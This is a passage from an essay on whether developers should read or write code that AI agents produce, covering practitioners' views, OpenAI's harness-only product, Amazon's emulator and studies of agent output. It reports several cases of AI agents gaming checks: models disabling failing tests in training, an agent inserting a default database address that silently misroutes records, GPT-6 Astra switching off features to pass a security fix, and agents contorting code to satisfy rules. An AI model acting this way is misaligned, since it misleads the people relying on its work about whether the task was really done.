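Zechner's argument ends with repair. A developer whose program has become a mess will probably ask an agent to clean it up. The agent first has to find all the code that needs changing and any existing code it can reuse, so it searches for words and opens the files that look relevant. Zechner says the share of relevant code that a search finds, called its recall, falls as the program grows, whatever search tool the agent has.

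Suppose the bakery's program contains several copies of the price calculation, the tax rate on cakes changes, and an agent has to update every copy. It finds each copy with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it finds them all is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 with 5 copies

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 with 20 copies

With 20 copies, the agent finds 19 on average, but almost two times in three it misses at least one, and some page of the website still charges the old tax. If the program has also grown so much that recall has dropped to 0.90, the chance of a complete change falls to 12 percent. When an agent builds a new page and doesn't find the existing calculation, it writes another one, which makes later changes even more likely to be incomplete.

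The probabilities here are invented, because Zechner gives no figures. The result also depends on the misses being independent. If they were, a second search would cut the chance of overlooking any one copy from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and the agent would find all 20 copies 95 percent of the time. In practice, an agent that searches for "price" and misses a copy because that code uses the word "amount" may miss it again for the same reason. Good tests on every page would catch the wrong tax, and so would a different search.

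In November 2025 Zechner blamed the models' training, which he thinks makes them tend to read only parts of files. He wrote that pull requests to pi often failed because the contributor's agent hadn't found what it needed. Newer models may well search more thoroughly, in which case the decline would start later.

The surest protection is to have only one copy. The chance of a complete change is then the chance of finding that copy, which is 95 percent at first and 90 percent once recall has dropped. A miss is obvious because no price changes at all. This part of the argument is therefore a reason for good structure, but it leaves open whether a person has to type the code to get it.

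### What Zechner would write himself

Zechner argues that people should write by hand whatever gives a system its character, including its architecture and its APIs, the agreed ways one part of a program may call another. For the bakery, the developer would write the pricing function, decide what order information it takes, and leave the receipts and the sales report to an agent. For everything else, Zechner suggests limiting the code generated each day to what the developer can review.

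He would happily give an agent work that it can do without understanding the whole system, as long as he can check the result and nobody's life or income depends on it. He likes to have agents reproduce customers' bugs, and he mentions letting one experiment with ways to make an app start faster. But he warns that an agent that measures only start-up time will ignore everything else, including whether the code is still correct.

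A daily limit would slow Steinberger down a great deal. Suppose a developer can carefully review 300 lines an hour for four hours a day, or 1,200 lines a day. At that rate, Steinberger would have needed twelve and a half working days to read OpenClaw's first plugin system, a 15,000-line change that codex made in a night. But his team was still repairing the plugins three months later. Nobody can say how much of that work a careful reading in January would have prevented, since much of the trouble appeared only on other people's computers.

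Zechner wants people to write the core because the work creates friction, which helps a developer learn what he wants to build and how the system feels. This is close to the argument Steinberger rejected in December. But Zechner also allows pair programming with an agent, and says the useful friction can come from "seeing it being built up step by step". It seems he would be satisfied if a developer watched closely while an agent built the pricing function. Steinberger does something similar when he watches the code stream past, but he watches several agents at once and picks out the parts he thinks are important.

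In his talk, Zechner said more firmly that people should read every line of critical code and write the code that involves important decisions themselves. He also defended working slowly because it makes a team choose which features are worth having. Steinberger would agree about the features, since he too says that every addition has a downside.

### Willison's reply and his later practice

Willison (2026) linked to Zechner's essay on the day it appeared, in a short post also titled *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*. He called Zechner "exactly right" about how mistakes accumulate and how easily a program grows beyond what its developers can reason about. He wrote that changes a team would once have considered for weeks now arrive in a few hours. He also thought pi's role in OpenClaw gave Zechner's opinion extra weight.

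But he was "not convinced writing by hand is the best way to address this". Typing is no longer the bottleneck in software development, so he wanted a new balance between speed and careful thought, though he didn't say what that balance would be.

In the following months he reviewed less of his own code line by line. He had always distinguished vibe coding from agentic engineering, the professional use of agents by people who take responsibility for the result. In a post from the spring or early summer, listed in Willison's *104 posts tagged "vibe-coding"*, he describes a "disturbing realization" that the two had started to converge in his own work.

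By August he had a clearer position. He wrote, in an entry collected in Willison's *71 posts tagged "agentic-engineering"*, that a developer has to be able to tell an agent confidently what to change and then verify confidently that it has done so. Sometimes this means reviewing every line, but he said there are other ways to check a change and that "eyeballing" every line was never the best one. In October he quoted an article about Anthropic's Claude Code team that replaces the question of whether a human read the code with two others: what could go wrong with a change, and which check is the right one to catch it.

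Willison still relies on close human attention where the stakes are high, as his work in September shows. He and Alex Garcia had three models audit Datasette, his tool for publishing databases, for security flaws, then spent almost a week working on the fixes and reviewing them. For most of the flaws, one of the two men produced a test that exposed the problem and the other produced the repair, so both looked at it. Willison wrote that some of the bugs were very subtle and that the models had helped find them. His approach doesn't closely match either a strict rule that people must write the core or a habit of leaving code unread.

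He found a far more extreme case in October. Spawn is an online game in which players change the world by describing what they want. According to its founder, Jacob Sansbury, agents change the live program directly, release at least once an hour, can undo a broken change in 30 seconds and use more than $3 million worth of tokens a month. Willison thought this was working surprisingly well for a game but had trouble imagining it where mistakes would be more serious. Sansbury also reported that when GPT-6 Astra applied the fixes from a security review, it turned off the insecure features. A check for security holes alone would not have caught this problem.

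Willison also has a little evidence on whether later models can clean up after earlier ones. In January he had vibe-coded pwasm, a program written entirely in Python that runs WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers use. About ten months later he had Claude Opus 5.5 look for improvements. After 42 commits, with very little further instruction, pwasm handled almost all of the WebAssembly specification. Willison says he still wouldn't trust it "at all". The new model clearly extended old, unread code, which Zechner had mocked people for expecting. But this doesn't show that pwasm is now easier to change, and WebAssembly has a detailed specification that an agent can test against, which most products lack.

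### Ronacher on people who give in to the machine

Ronacher's position is less clear than Zechner's. In *A Year Of Vibes*, on 22 December, Ronacher (2025) wrote, "What I haven't managed this year is to give in to the machine." He still treated his work as ordinary software engineering and reviewed a lot of it. But he had seen some people stop doing so and "be quite successful with this", and he couldn't yet explain it.

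Ronacher doesn't say whom he had in mind. Elsewhere in the post he mentions Steinberger, by first name, as the friend who got him hooked on Claude and then moved to codex. The admission carries some weight because it goes against Ronacher's own habits. It is still an impression, and he complains in the same post that he has only "vibes" to back up his own preferences too. Like Steinberger, he wants to see the prompts behind a pull request, but he is much less relaxed about the code that comes with them and considers unreviewed contributions an insult to anyone who doesn't work that way.

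In 2026 Ronacher gave a talk with Cristina Poncela Cubeiro, a colleague at Earendil who learned to program with AI tools from the start. In *The Friction Is Your Judgment* (Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro, 2026), they argue that some friction in software development is useful because it makes people stop before they do something serious. Their main example is a program that reads its database address from a settings file. When the file is unreadable, the agent adds a default address so that the program will run, because training has rewarded models for getting past obstacles. The program starts but writes its records to the wrong place, and nobody notices for two hours.

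An engineer who typed that default might have felt uneasy about it, but Ronacher says an agent has no such unease to hold it back. Steinberger's warning signs may not catch the problem either, because with the default in place, the agent finishes sooner, the first attempt succeeds, and the few lines that scroll past look like sensible error handling.

Poncela Cubeiro has found that agents do better in libraries than in products. A library does one defined job for other programs. In a product, what a page shows may depend on the user's permissions, an unpaid bill and which features are switched on for that customer, so an agent can make an edit that is reasonable in one file but wrong for the whole product. This difference also makes pi a poor comparison for OpenClaw. Pi has a small core with a narrow purpose, while OpenClaw connects many services to one another and to the user's computer,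 so if pi is tidier, Zechner's working methods are only one possible reason.

She describes the refactoring of an assistant with three clear stages: receiving a message, passing it to the agent and handling the output. The code within each stage was fairly orderly, but the code between them was messy because agents had added format conversions and stored information that didn't belong there. A developer who has designed the main parts therefore still has to watch the code that connects them.

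### What a rule can catch and what a person must decide

Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro turn many of their preferences into automatic rules rather than asking anyone to go back to typing code. All database queries have to go through one interface. No two functions may share a name, so an agent's search leads straight to the right one. Pages have to use a common set of buttons and input fields. Code must not catch every possible error and carry on, as the program with the default address did. In terms of the bakery's 20 copies, the single interface reduces the number of places an agent has to find, and unique names make each place easier to find.

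The developer Geoffrey Huntley relies on the same kind of check, though he argues that nobody should type code by hand any more. In a passage that Willison quotes, Huntley says instructions in AGENTS.md leave a gap that grows with time. He instead writes a check that rejects the commit and tells the agent what to do, and he says compliance is then "ten out of ten". OpenAI has taken such checks much further in a product with no hand-written code.

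Some changes need a person because the code doesn't contain all the information needed to judge them. Whether it is safe to alter a database, for example, depends on how much data the live system holds and what other work the change would delay. Ronacher's team has an extension for pi that reviews changes. It sends ordinary bugs and broken rules back to the agent, and puts changes to database structure, changes to permissions and new outside packages on a separate list for a human. The list doesn't block anything, so an engineer in a hurry can ignore it.

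OpenClaw's Nextcloud adapter, which accepted commands from anyone using the display name "alice", shows how this might help. The code that decided whose commands to accept dealt with permissions, so the extension should have put it on the human's list. A person would then have had to read only a few lines out of many thousands. Catching the flaw would still have depended on the reviewing model recognising that the function dealt with permissions, and on the person thinking about display names.

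Ronacher believes in friction but can still fail to feel it. He told the audience about finding code that had failed in production, then discovering that he had committed it himself with an agent's help. He has since described another kind of friction, which affects teams. A programmer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code used to have to read it and ask questions. Much of that effort was wasted, but some of it helped the two find out whether they still agreed about the system. "This friction synchronizes people," he wrote in July 2026, in an essay that Willison quotes. Steinberger was working alone in December and had nobody to synchronise with. His team now relies largely on a shared OpenClaw to stay synchronised.

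### A dashboard designed again from a blank page

Of the engineers discussed here, the developer of k10s, the dashboard for large groups of computers, left the structure of his program to an agent for the longest before stopping. He noticed the damage only after about seven months, when one object in one huge file connected nearly all the program's parts. In May 2026 he published "I'm going back to writing code by hand", which led to a long discussion on Hacker News.

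Someone there asked why he didn't just have the AI break up the big file. He answered that he had tried that first. Claude explained the tangled code well, but he had it refactor the program three or four times, and each attempt introduced bugs that were harder to track down than the original ones. So many parts relied on the central object in unstated ways that removing one disturbed others. Each attempt also used up his daily Claude allowance before the program was stable again.

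This is consistent with Zechner's prediction that agents won't be able to repair such a mess, but probably not with his explanation. A file of 1,690 lines might be 20,000 tokens, a small fraction of a modern context window. Claude could find the code but had trouble working out what would break when it moved something. Codex had made comparable changes to OpenClaw in about three hours, so the outcome must also depend on the program, the tests and the person giving instructions.

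The developer, who posts on Hacker News as dropbox_miner, then decided to rewrite k10s. His title, *I'm going back to writing code by hand*, makes the change sound bigger than it was. When a commenter suspected that he only meant to write better instructions for Claude, he replied that he was "drawing the boxes before any code exists", but agreed that the commenter was partly right. He still writes rules in CLAUDE.md, the file of instructions that Claude Code reads, including one that forbids any screen to touch another screen's data. But he says such rules work only if somebody has designed the architecture first, because they are just a way to pass the design to the AI. He thinks his mistake was to design nothing and expect Claude to make consistent structural decisions over 30 sessions.

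By that account, he skipped the design work that Steinberger still does himself. So k10s is strong evidence against letting an agent design the system as well as write the code, but only weak evidence against Steinberger's method.

Another programmer in the discussion doubted that the new rules would hold for long. Sooner or later, he argued, the developer will want a feature that conflicts with one of them, such as a summary page that combines figures from two screens. The developer can give up the feature, add it in a clumsy way that respects the rule, or change the rule, and any of the three may be right. In this programmer's experience, a model picks among them no better than chance and tends to twist the code until it satisfies the rule. Agents also don't complain, as people do, when a design forces them into that. This is the late-2025 argument again, and it is strongest here because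 designing by hand at the start doesn't show the developer later that the program has outgrown the design. The programmer offered no measurements, and Steinberger would answer that such contortions take an agent noticeably longer.

One person in the thread supports his family with a software business he runs alone, with heavy use of AI. He says its annual recurring revenue went from nothing to about $350,000 in ten months. His compromise is to carefully review the parts where a hidden bug would be expensive and spend about two seconds on a minor page in his own admin panel. He also sets aside time for cleanup, which now takes him an hour instead of days.

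### If agents wrote perfect code

Most of these objections would weaken if agents made fewer mistakes. Thorsten Ball and Doug Turnbull have reasons for writing code that would survive.

Ball writes some of a new program by hand because doing so teaches him what the program should do. Once, while typing a list of clients, he realised there would only ever be one client. Somebody at a meetup in Singapore teased him about this habit because he had just told the audience that agents now work well with less supervision. He replied that building software means learning. Ball calls typing "one way" to learn, and thinks it is unnecessary in most cases.

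In the same newsletter he praised a different way of staying close to the work. The developers of the web browser Ladybird were moving its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The person in charge chose what to convert, in what order, and what the new code should look like, and he steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. Codex had converted VibeTunnel's forwarder from a two-sentence prompt, but a JavaScript engine has to run almost any page on the web. Converting one is a much bigger job with far more room for subtle errors, so the extra steering was probably justified.

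In July 2026, Turnbull, who teaches courses on search technology and blogs as softwaredoug, objected to the idea that engineers should build only the "factory", meaning the tests and instructions around the agents, and leave the code alone. Agents write the vast majority of his code, but he still recommends writing some by hand. He thinks English is too vague for some kinds of thinking, so he would rather sketch an algorithm in steps that a computer can run. He also struggles to pay attention when he only reads and approves changes. His recommendation, he says, doesn't depend on agents being worse than people at writing code.

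In his best example, he carelessly told an agent one morning, before his first coffee, to keep some information in the browser's local storage. Everything else in the program went through a database on the server. The agents treated his remark as a decision to preserve, and over time they added so much code around it that he thinks the program may have tripled in length. He discovered this when he looked at the code, and he improved the design by deleting parts of it.

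A more capable agent might have made this worse by protecting the mistake more thoroughly. Steinberger's habit of asking what could be refactored might have exposed the mistake, if the model had flagged a problem with its user's instruction. Turnbull concedes that people can find such problems without writing any code, but he says he notices more, and cares more about the result, when he does some of the work himself.

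## OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

The "factory" that Turnbull objects to already existed at OpenAI. In late August 2025, a small team there started a software product with the rule that no one on the team would write code by hand. Ryan Lopopolo, one of the engineers, described the first five months in *Harness engineering* (2026). The team put most of its effort into the harness, which is everything around a model that shapes its work, such as tools, instructions and automatic checks.

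Steinberger protects a program's structure by watching how his agents behave, and Zechner does it by writing or closely reading the core. Lopopolo's team uses automatic rules that reject code in the wrong place, even when nobody has noticed a problem.

### A million lines in five months

Codex wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and the first version of AGENTS.md. By February 2026 it had produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work, and the team later grew to seven. They estimate that it took a tenth of the time they would have needed by hand. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, some every day. Lopopolo didn't say what it was, but someone on the team later said online that it was an internal prototype much like the current Codex app.

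Lopopolo gives an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. The daily growth in code for each engineer was therefore about

1,000,000 ÷ 1,500 × 3.5 ≈ 2,300 lines

That is nearly twice the 1,200 lines a day that a careful reviewer could review under the assumptions used earlier for Steinberger's plugin system. The team doesn't require people to review pull requests, and agents now do almost all the reviewing.

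Progress was slow at first. Lopopolo says codex was capable enough but lacked the tools and structure it needed, so whenever it failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had codex build it. They made it possible to start a separate copy of the app for every change, and gave codex access to the browser and the logs. Codex could then reproduce a bug, film it, fix it and film the result. Some jobs ran for more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

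Steinberger also treats a struggling agent as a warning, but he usually responds by correcting the code or his own prompt. Lopopolo's team adds a tool, a note or a rule that every later agent gets. This takes a far more elaborate setup than Steinberger used in December, and he prefers simple ones.

### Six layers

The team divided the product into areas, such as the app's settings, and gave each area the same layers:

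Types → Config → Repo → Service → Runtime → UI

In this kind of design, Types usually describes the data, Config holds settings, and Repo reads and writes stored records. Service contains the business rules, Runtime runs them, and UI draws the screens. Dependencies can go in only one direction, so a screen can get a price from the pricing service, but the pricing service can't use anything that belongs to a screen. Logins and other things needed throughout the program come in through a single interface called Providers.

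One-way dependencies help prevent the kind of tangle that k10s became, because they limit how far a change can spread. Under OpenAI's rules, someone who redesigns a screen can be fairly sure that the redesign won't change the prices.

Lopopolo says that companies usually put off such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that a team using agents needs it early. Codex also wrote the linters, which enforce the rules by examining code without running it. Some check dependencies, and others limit file size or require consistent names. Ronacher's team has similar checks, though OpenAI's cover how the whole program is divided. Codex has a lot of freedom within these boundaries. For example, it has to check the form of incoming data before using it, but it can choose how.

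### An allergen list in the wrong layer

Suppose the bakery's program has these six layers and the owner again wants allergens on the cake boxes. The allergen list is in the UI layer because, until now, only the product page has shown it. The code that prepares labels is in the Service layer.

1. The agent finds the list in the product page's code and has the label code fetch it from there. The label prints correctly and the test passes.
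2. The linter goes through the files that the label code depends on, finds one in the UI layer and rejects the change.
3. The error message tells the agent what to do: "Service code must not use UI code. Move shared product data to Repo and read it from there."
4. The agent moves the list into the code that looks up cakes, changes both the page and the label to get it there, and runs the checks again. They pass.

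The developer who worked by hand made much the same repair because she felt friction, which nobody felt here. Someone still had to choose the layers, but that person never saw this change.

OpenAI's team writes its linter's error messages as instructions because they go straight into the text the model works from. If the message had been only "forbidden dependency", the agent might have copied the allergen list into the label code. The linter would have accepted that, since a copy doesn't depend on the original. If the baker then added hazelnuts to a recipe and the agent updated only the page, the box would carry a dangerous label. The copied price calculation on the bakery's bulk-order page would also have passed this linter.

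### Cleaning up after codex

Codex imitates whatever code it finds, including the bad parts. At first the team's engineers spent every Friday removing what they called "AI slop", and they couldn't keep up. They then wrote down "golden principles", one of which is to use shared code instead of writing another version of it. Agents regularly search the program for violations, grade each part of it and propose small refactors. A person can review most of these in under a minute, and they merge automatically.

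Such a search might have found the bulk-order copy within days instead of six months later, when the tax rate changed. But it is less reliable than the linter, because an agent has to recognise that two pieces of code do the same job.

The documentation went through a similar change. The team began with one enormous AGENTS.md, which took up space in the context window and quickly went out of date. The file is now about 100 lines long and points to a docs folder with designs, plans and a list of known technical debt. Automatic checks keep these pages linked and up to date, and an agent looks for any that no longer match the code. When the engineers make a decision in Slack, they also record it where codex can read it.

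The team has many rules, but few checks block a merge, and the engineers often leave intermittent test failures for a later run. Lopopolo argues that the team loses more by waiting than by correcting mistakes later, though he says the same policy would be irresponsible in a team that produced less. An intermittent failure may come from a race condition, like the one in Steinberger's Mac app. A team could accept that risk in an internal trial, but it would be reckless to do so in software that handles payments.

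### Doubts about the million lines

Lopopolo reports no defect rates or token costs, and no second team built the same product by hand for comparison. The tenfold saving is the team's own guess, and OpenAI sells Codex. The count of 1,500 pull requests also leaves out failed work. A team member later said the team threw away results that didn't meet its standards, probably more than half of all agent runs.

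Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how an architecture made entirely by agents will hold up over years. The project had been running for five months, less time than the k10s developer took to notice that his program was a mess. Lopopolo also warns against expecting the same results without a similar investment in the harness. He doesn't describe a case where the layers themselves turned out to be wrong, which would be a harder problem than code that breaks the rules.

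Some programmers who discussed the post saw the million lines as a sign of a problem. One compared the number to Python's standard library, including its tests. Outsiders didn't know what the prototype did, so they couldn't say how much of the code it needed. Part of the total was documentation and internal tools, and some of the extra code was deliberate. For example, the engineers had Codex write a small helper for running tasks in parallel, although public packages do this. They wanted the helper to fit their monitoring and have complete tests. That is a reasonable choice, but a larger program gives every later agent more code to search.

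Another worry is that people won't be able to work on the code. The team wants it to be easy for codex to work with first and accepts that it won't always suit human taste. The layers and documentation should help a person navigate it, but someone who has never read the code will still be slow to fix it when the product is down and codex fails.

### Horthy's case against relying on checks

Dex Horthy has been in that position. He runs HumanLayer, which makes tools for working with coding agents, and he described its experience in a 2026 conference talk, *Why Software Factories Fail*. The company stopped reading its code in July 2025. Three months later, it hit a problem that the agent couldn't solve through any amount of prompting or research, so people had to dig through the code they had stopped reading. The site was down while they did this, and Horthy was miserable.

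Horthy's slides include Lopopolo's post and a June message from Steinberger, who wrote that developers should stop prompting agents and start "designing loops that prompt your agents". In December, Steinberger was still prompting each agent himself.

Horthy argues that a better harness can't fix what is really a problem with how companies train the models. He illustrates this with a bug in fastlane, a tool written in Ruby that crashed when a value was missing. The example comes from a benchmark, but he says training tasks have much the same form:

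1. The training software restores the program to its state before a person fixed the bug.
2. The model tries to fix it without seeing the person's solution or the new tests.
3. The software undoes any changes the model made to test files, because models sometimes disable tests that fail.
4. It runs the old tests and the hidden new ones. The model scores 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

In training, a clean fix and a clumsy one get the same score. If the bakery's bulk-order page were a training task, an agent that copied the price calculation would score as well as one that reused it. The copy causes harm only months later, and nobody has a good way to count that harm against the decision that caused it.

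This is a good explanation of why models write code that works but is hard to change. It is a weaker argument against OpenAI's linters, which need no taste because they only compare dependencies with a list of permitted ones. It is stronger against the team's reviewing and cleaning agents, which depend on a model's judgement. Horthy says that a model that knew what good code looked like would probably have written it in the first place. That goes too far, because an agent told to look for duplicates can find one it overlooked while building something else, although somebody first has to know that duplicates are worth looking for.

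Horthy admits he can't prove that models make programs worse over time, because he knows of no good benchmark for it. His trial began with older models, before the first commit to OpenAI's product, and he doesn't say how strict the trial's automatic checks were. His company sells software for the method he recommends.

That method brings people back to plan the code before the agent writes it and to read it afterwards. They first agree on what a feature should do and how the components will fit together. Then they settle details that others leave to the model, such as which functions to write, what data each one takes and which calls which. They also decide the order of the work and how to test each step. They skip these steps for small changes. Horthy reckons that 30 minutes of planning can save hours of review, which makes it feasible to read every line. On the bulk-order page, a plan of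 which function calls which would have shown at once whether the page used the existing price calculation.

### Majors on throwing code away

Charity Majors, who co-founded Honeycomb, where Liz Fong-Jones works, also thinks agents demand more engineering discipline. But in her June 2026 essay *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, she doubts that reading lines of code is the best use of that discipline. She writes that people are bad at repetitive, detailed checking, so such checking is a poor argument for keeping humans in software. She isn't telling teams to abandon code review now. In a passage that Willison reposted, she says that lines of code went from something teams treasured to something "disposable and regenerable" almost overnight.

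If code is disposable, the knowledge in it has to exist somewhere else. Majors borrows a test from Chad Fowler, who coined the term "immutable infrastructure" for servers that engineers replace instead of repairing. Fowler asks developers to imagine deleting their entire program. If they couldn't rebuild it, the code was the only record of what the program was supposed to do. Honeycomb already does something similar with machines. Every Tuesday it shuts down the oldest server in one of its data systems to check that the replacement process works.

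The bakery would probably fail the test. The owner could describe the 10 percent discount, but perhaps not how the program rounds the tax or what it refunds when a customer returns one of three cakes. Majors says the tools for regenerating code from a description don't exist yet, and she doubts anyone can write down everything users expect.

A written record can also be wrong. If an agent had rebuilt OpenClaw's Telegram adapter from its original tests, the new adapter would have had the same flaw in its username check, because one of the tests required that flaw.

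Majors would like to review documents that show how a program's architecture is changing, instead of inferring it from the code. OpenAI's team has an early version of these documents: a map of the layers, recorded plans and grades for each part. One person reading 1,200 lines a day would need more than three years of working days to read the million lines. An engineer could review a change to the list of permitted dependencies in minutes, but would then rely on the linters alone to confirm that the code still matched the list.

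### Amazon's emulator

In November 2026 Amazon released a program that comes much closer to passing the deletion test. AWS Emulator imitates Amazon's cloud services on a developer's own computer, so a person or an agent can test software without an account. Matthew Goldberg, who started the project, says in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (2026) that his team hasn't written or reviewed any of the code.

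Goldberg got the idea when Anthropic showed that agents could build a C compiler on their own. He concluded that an agent could do this if it had a precise specification and a working version to compare against. Amazon had both, since it publishes formal descriptions of the services it runs. From one simple prompt, Amazon's agent Kiro produced a passable imitation of SQS, a service that passes messages between programs, in 15 minutes. Kiro imitated the rest of AWS over a weekend, with obvious gaps. Making the imitation fit for customers took a lot more engineering.

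His colleague Swami Sivasubramanian explains the method in *AWS Emulator and the engineer's job when agents write the code* (2026). For example, when one program receives a message from SQS, the message should stay hidden from other programs for a set time. An agent writes a test for this and corrects the test until the real service passes it. Agents then change the emulator until it passes too. This removes a weakness of most agent-written tests, because an agent that has misunderstood the service will see its test fail on the real one.

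According to Radar Digital's *AWS Emulator* (2026), one group of agents writes the tests, a second runs them on the emulator, and a third fixes the differences. Each change must pass build, quality, security and compatibility checks before it can be merged. Radar Digital doesn't say what the quality check measures, so it's hard to tell whether it protects the structure as OpenAI's layer rules do. The project may also need such rules less. Sivasubramanian notes that it is built from more than 400 of Amazon's published descriptions, and these already divide much of the work into separate pieces. OpenAI's engineers had to invent their own divisions and had no finished product to copy.

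The emulator is useful but incomplete. Amazon publishes scores for how closely it matches the real services, and InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Emulator for Local Testing of 200+ Services by Coding Agents* (2026) lists limits in how it handles permissions and regions. Amazon warns in its documentation against using the emulator to check security. *AWS Emulator, hands-on* (2026) reports that a user called patricet ran 72 checks within about a week of the release. The emulator passed 66 but had trouble with Terraform, a common tool for setting up cloud services.

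Sivasubramanian remembers testing an early Amazon system in a simulation about 20 years ago. The simulation exposed most of the bugs that depended on timing, and running the system on real servers then revealed different ones. The emulator's structure will be easier to judge than that of OpenAI's prototype, because Amazon has put the code and tests on GitHub, where anyone can look for duplicated code or see how many files a small change touches.

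## What studies of agent-written code have measured

Researchers have searched hundreds of public projects for the kinds of flaws that outsiders can now look for in Amazon's emulator. Others have counted pull requests inside a company or quizzed people about code they had just written with AI. None of these studies tests whether an experienced user of agents can detect bad structure without reading the code, as Steinberger says he can, but one benchmark includes a few figures that are relevant to his claim.

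### Speed, from lines of code to releases

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company set no limit on spending for Cursor and Claude Code. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

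Other things changed at the company in that time, so the researchers compared each developer's output with their earlier output and then adjusted for the change in colleagues' output. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after she starts using Claude Code, while colleagues whose use of AI hasn't changed go from 20 to 22. Her output grew by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.36, a gain of 36 percent instead of 50.

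By this method, AI had raised output 1.46 times by April 2026. Only about 12 percent came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. The developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the true effect could be smaller. Two stricter estimates of the average gain were 14 and 18 percent, and neither was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Bug fixes rose faster than pull requests in general, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. They also couldn't confirm the large improvement that many programmers noticed in the models of late 2025, because a made-up model release in August 2025, which they entered as a check, seemed to have as large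 an effect as the real releases.

AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use newer technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, the difference fits Goedecke's distinction between new projects and large established systems. In an earlier trial that He and colleagues cite, experienced developers on mature open-source projects were 19 percent slower when they used the AI tools of early 2025.

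A merged pull request may still be a long way from a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone:

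| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Their explanation is that each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before, and that more of one is a poor substitute for the other. With their estimate of how poor a substitute it is, the gain at one stage is

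gain = [θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here A is the factor by which the previous stage's output has grown, and θ is how strongly this stage initially depends on that output. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code (A = 2) raises the next stage's output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent. The bakery's developer could have agents write ten new features a day, but he won't release many more if he has no more time than before to decide which are worth having.

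A sceptic on Hacker News had asked where all the new products were. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store since mid-2025, with smaller changes on two other sites. But on all four, new apps got no more use in their first three months than before. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves.

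None of these studies found a gain in finished software close to the tenfold saving that OpenAI's team estimated for itself. Steinberger could be right about his own speed, because he has cut much of the human work from the later stages by not reading most of the code. The average developer on GitHub still has to do that work, often with colleagues.

### Why a low revert rate says little about architecture

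At the company with the target, people did less of the checking as output grew. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about a fifth to 84 percent. Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) didn't rise.

This is decent evidence that the code didn't suddenly start to fail. But a team reverts a change when somebody soon notices the harm and can remove the change cleanly. The flaw in the bakery's bulk-order page goes unnoticed for six months. By then the cafés need the page, so the developer fixes the price calculation and leaves the page in place. The records then show one successful feature and one successful bug fix, and these two extra pull requests slightly lower the share of reverts.

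He and colleagues warn that revert rates don't capture defects, outages or maintenance problems. They also found no sign that developers had to fix bugs more often in the week or two after an AI-written change, but two weeks is too short for the bakery's mistake to show up. Revert rates would be even less useful for judging Steinberger's code. He almost never goes back to an earlier version, so his rate would be close to zero whatever the state of the code.

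### Complexity and architectural smells

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared code from 806 public projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with code from 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months.

The researchers ran SonarQube, a program that examines code without running it, on each project every month. The number of warnings about possible bugs, security holes and maintenance problems rose by 30 percent. The share of duplicated lines did not clearly change. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 42 percent. Each condition or loop adds to this score, and adds more if it is nested inside another, so three separate conditions add 3 points, while three nested inside each other add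 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

Much of the increase in complexity came from having more code, but after allowing for size, the projects that used Cursor were still about 9 percent more complex. The researchers estimated that complexity slows later work, which supports Steinberger's assumption that bad structure causes delays. Complexity can't explain the whole slowdown, since it would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor. The researchers suspect that many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

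The study's data don't show which models the developers used, but most adoptions came before Claude Code was widely available, and all came before the models Steinberger praised. SonarQube's scores also describe individual pieces of code more than how they fit together.

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, looked at how the pieces fit together. They studied 151 established Java projects, 74 of which had started to use agents, most often Claude Code. A tool called Arcan traced which parts of each program depend on which others, and counted four patterns known as architectural smells:

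- **Cyclic dependency:** parts depend on each other in a circle, as when the pricing code needs the receipt code and the receipt code needs the pricing code.
- **Unstable dependency:** a part relies on one that is less stable than itself. The code for the bakery's labels would do this if it got its allergens from the product page.
- **Hub-like dependency:** many parts depend on one part, which in turn depends on many others.
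- **God component:** one oversized part has too many jobs, much like the central object in k10s.

After six months, the projects with agents had 12.8 percent more code than expected, but the number of smells had barely changed (up 1.1 percent, well within the range of chance). The number of smells per thousand lines therefore fell, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement. If a program grows from 10,000 to 12,000 lines and keeps the same 30 smells, the rate falls from 3 to 2.5 per thousand lines.

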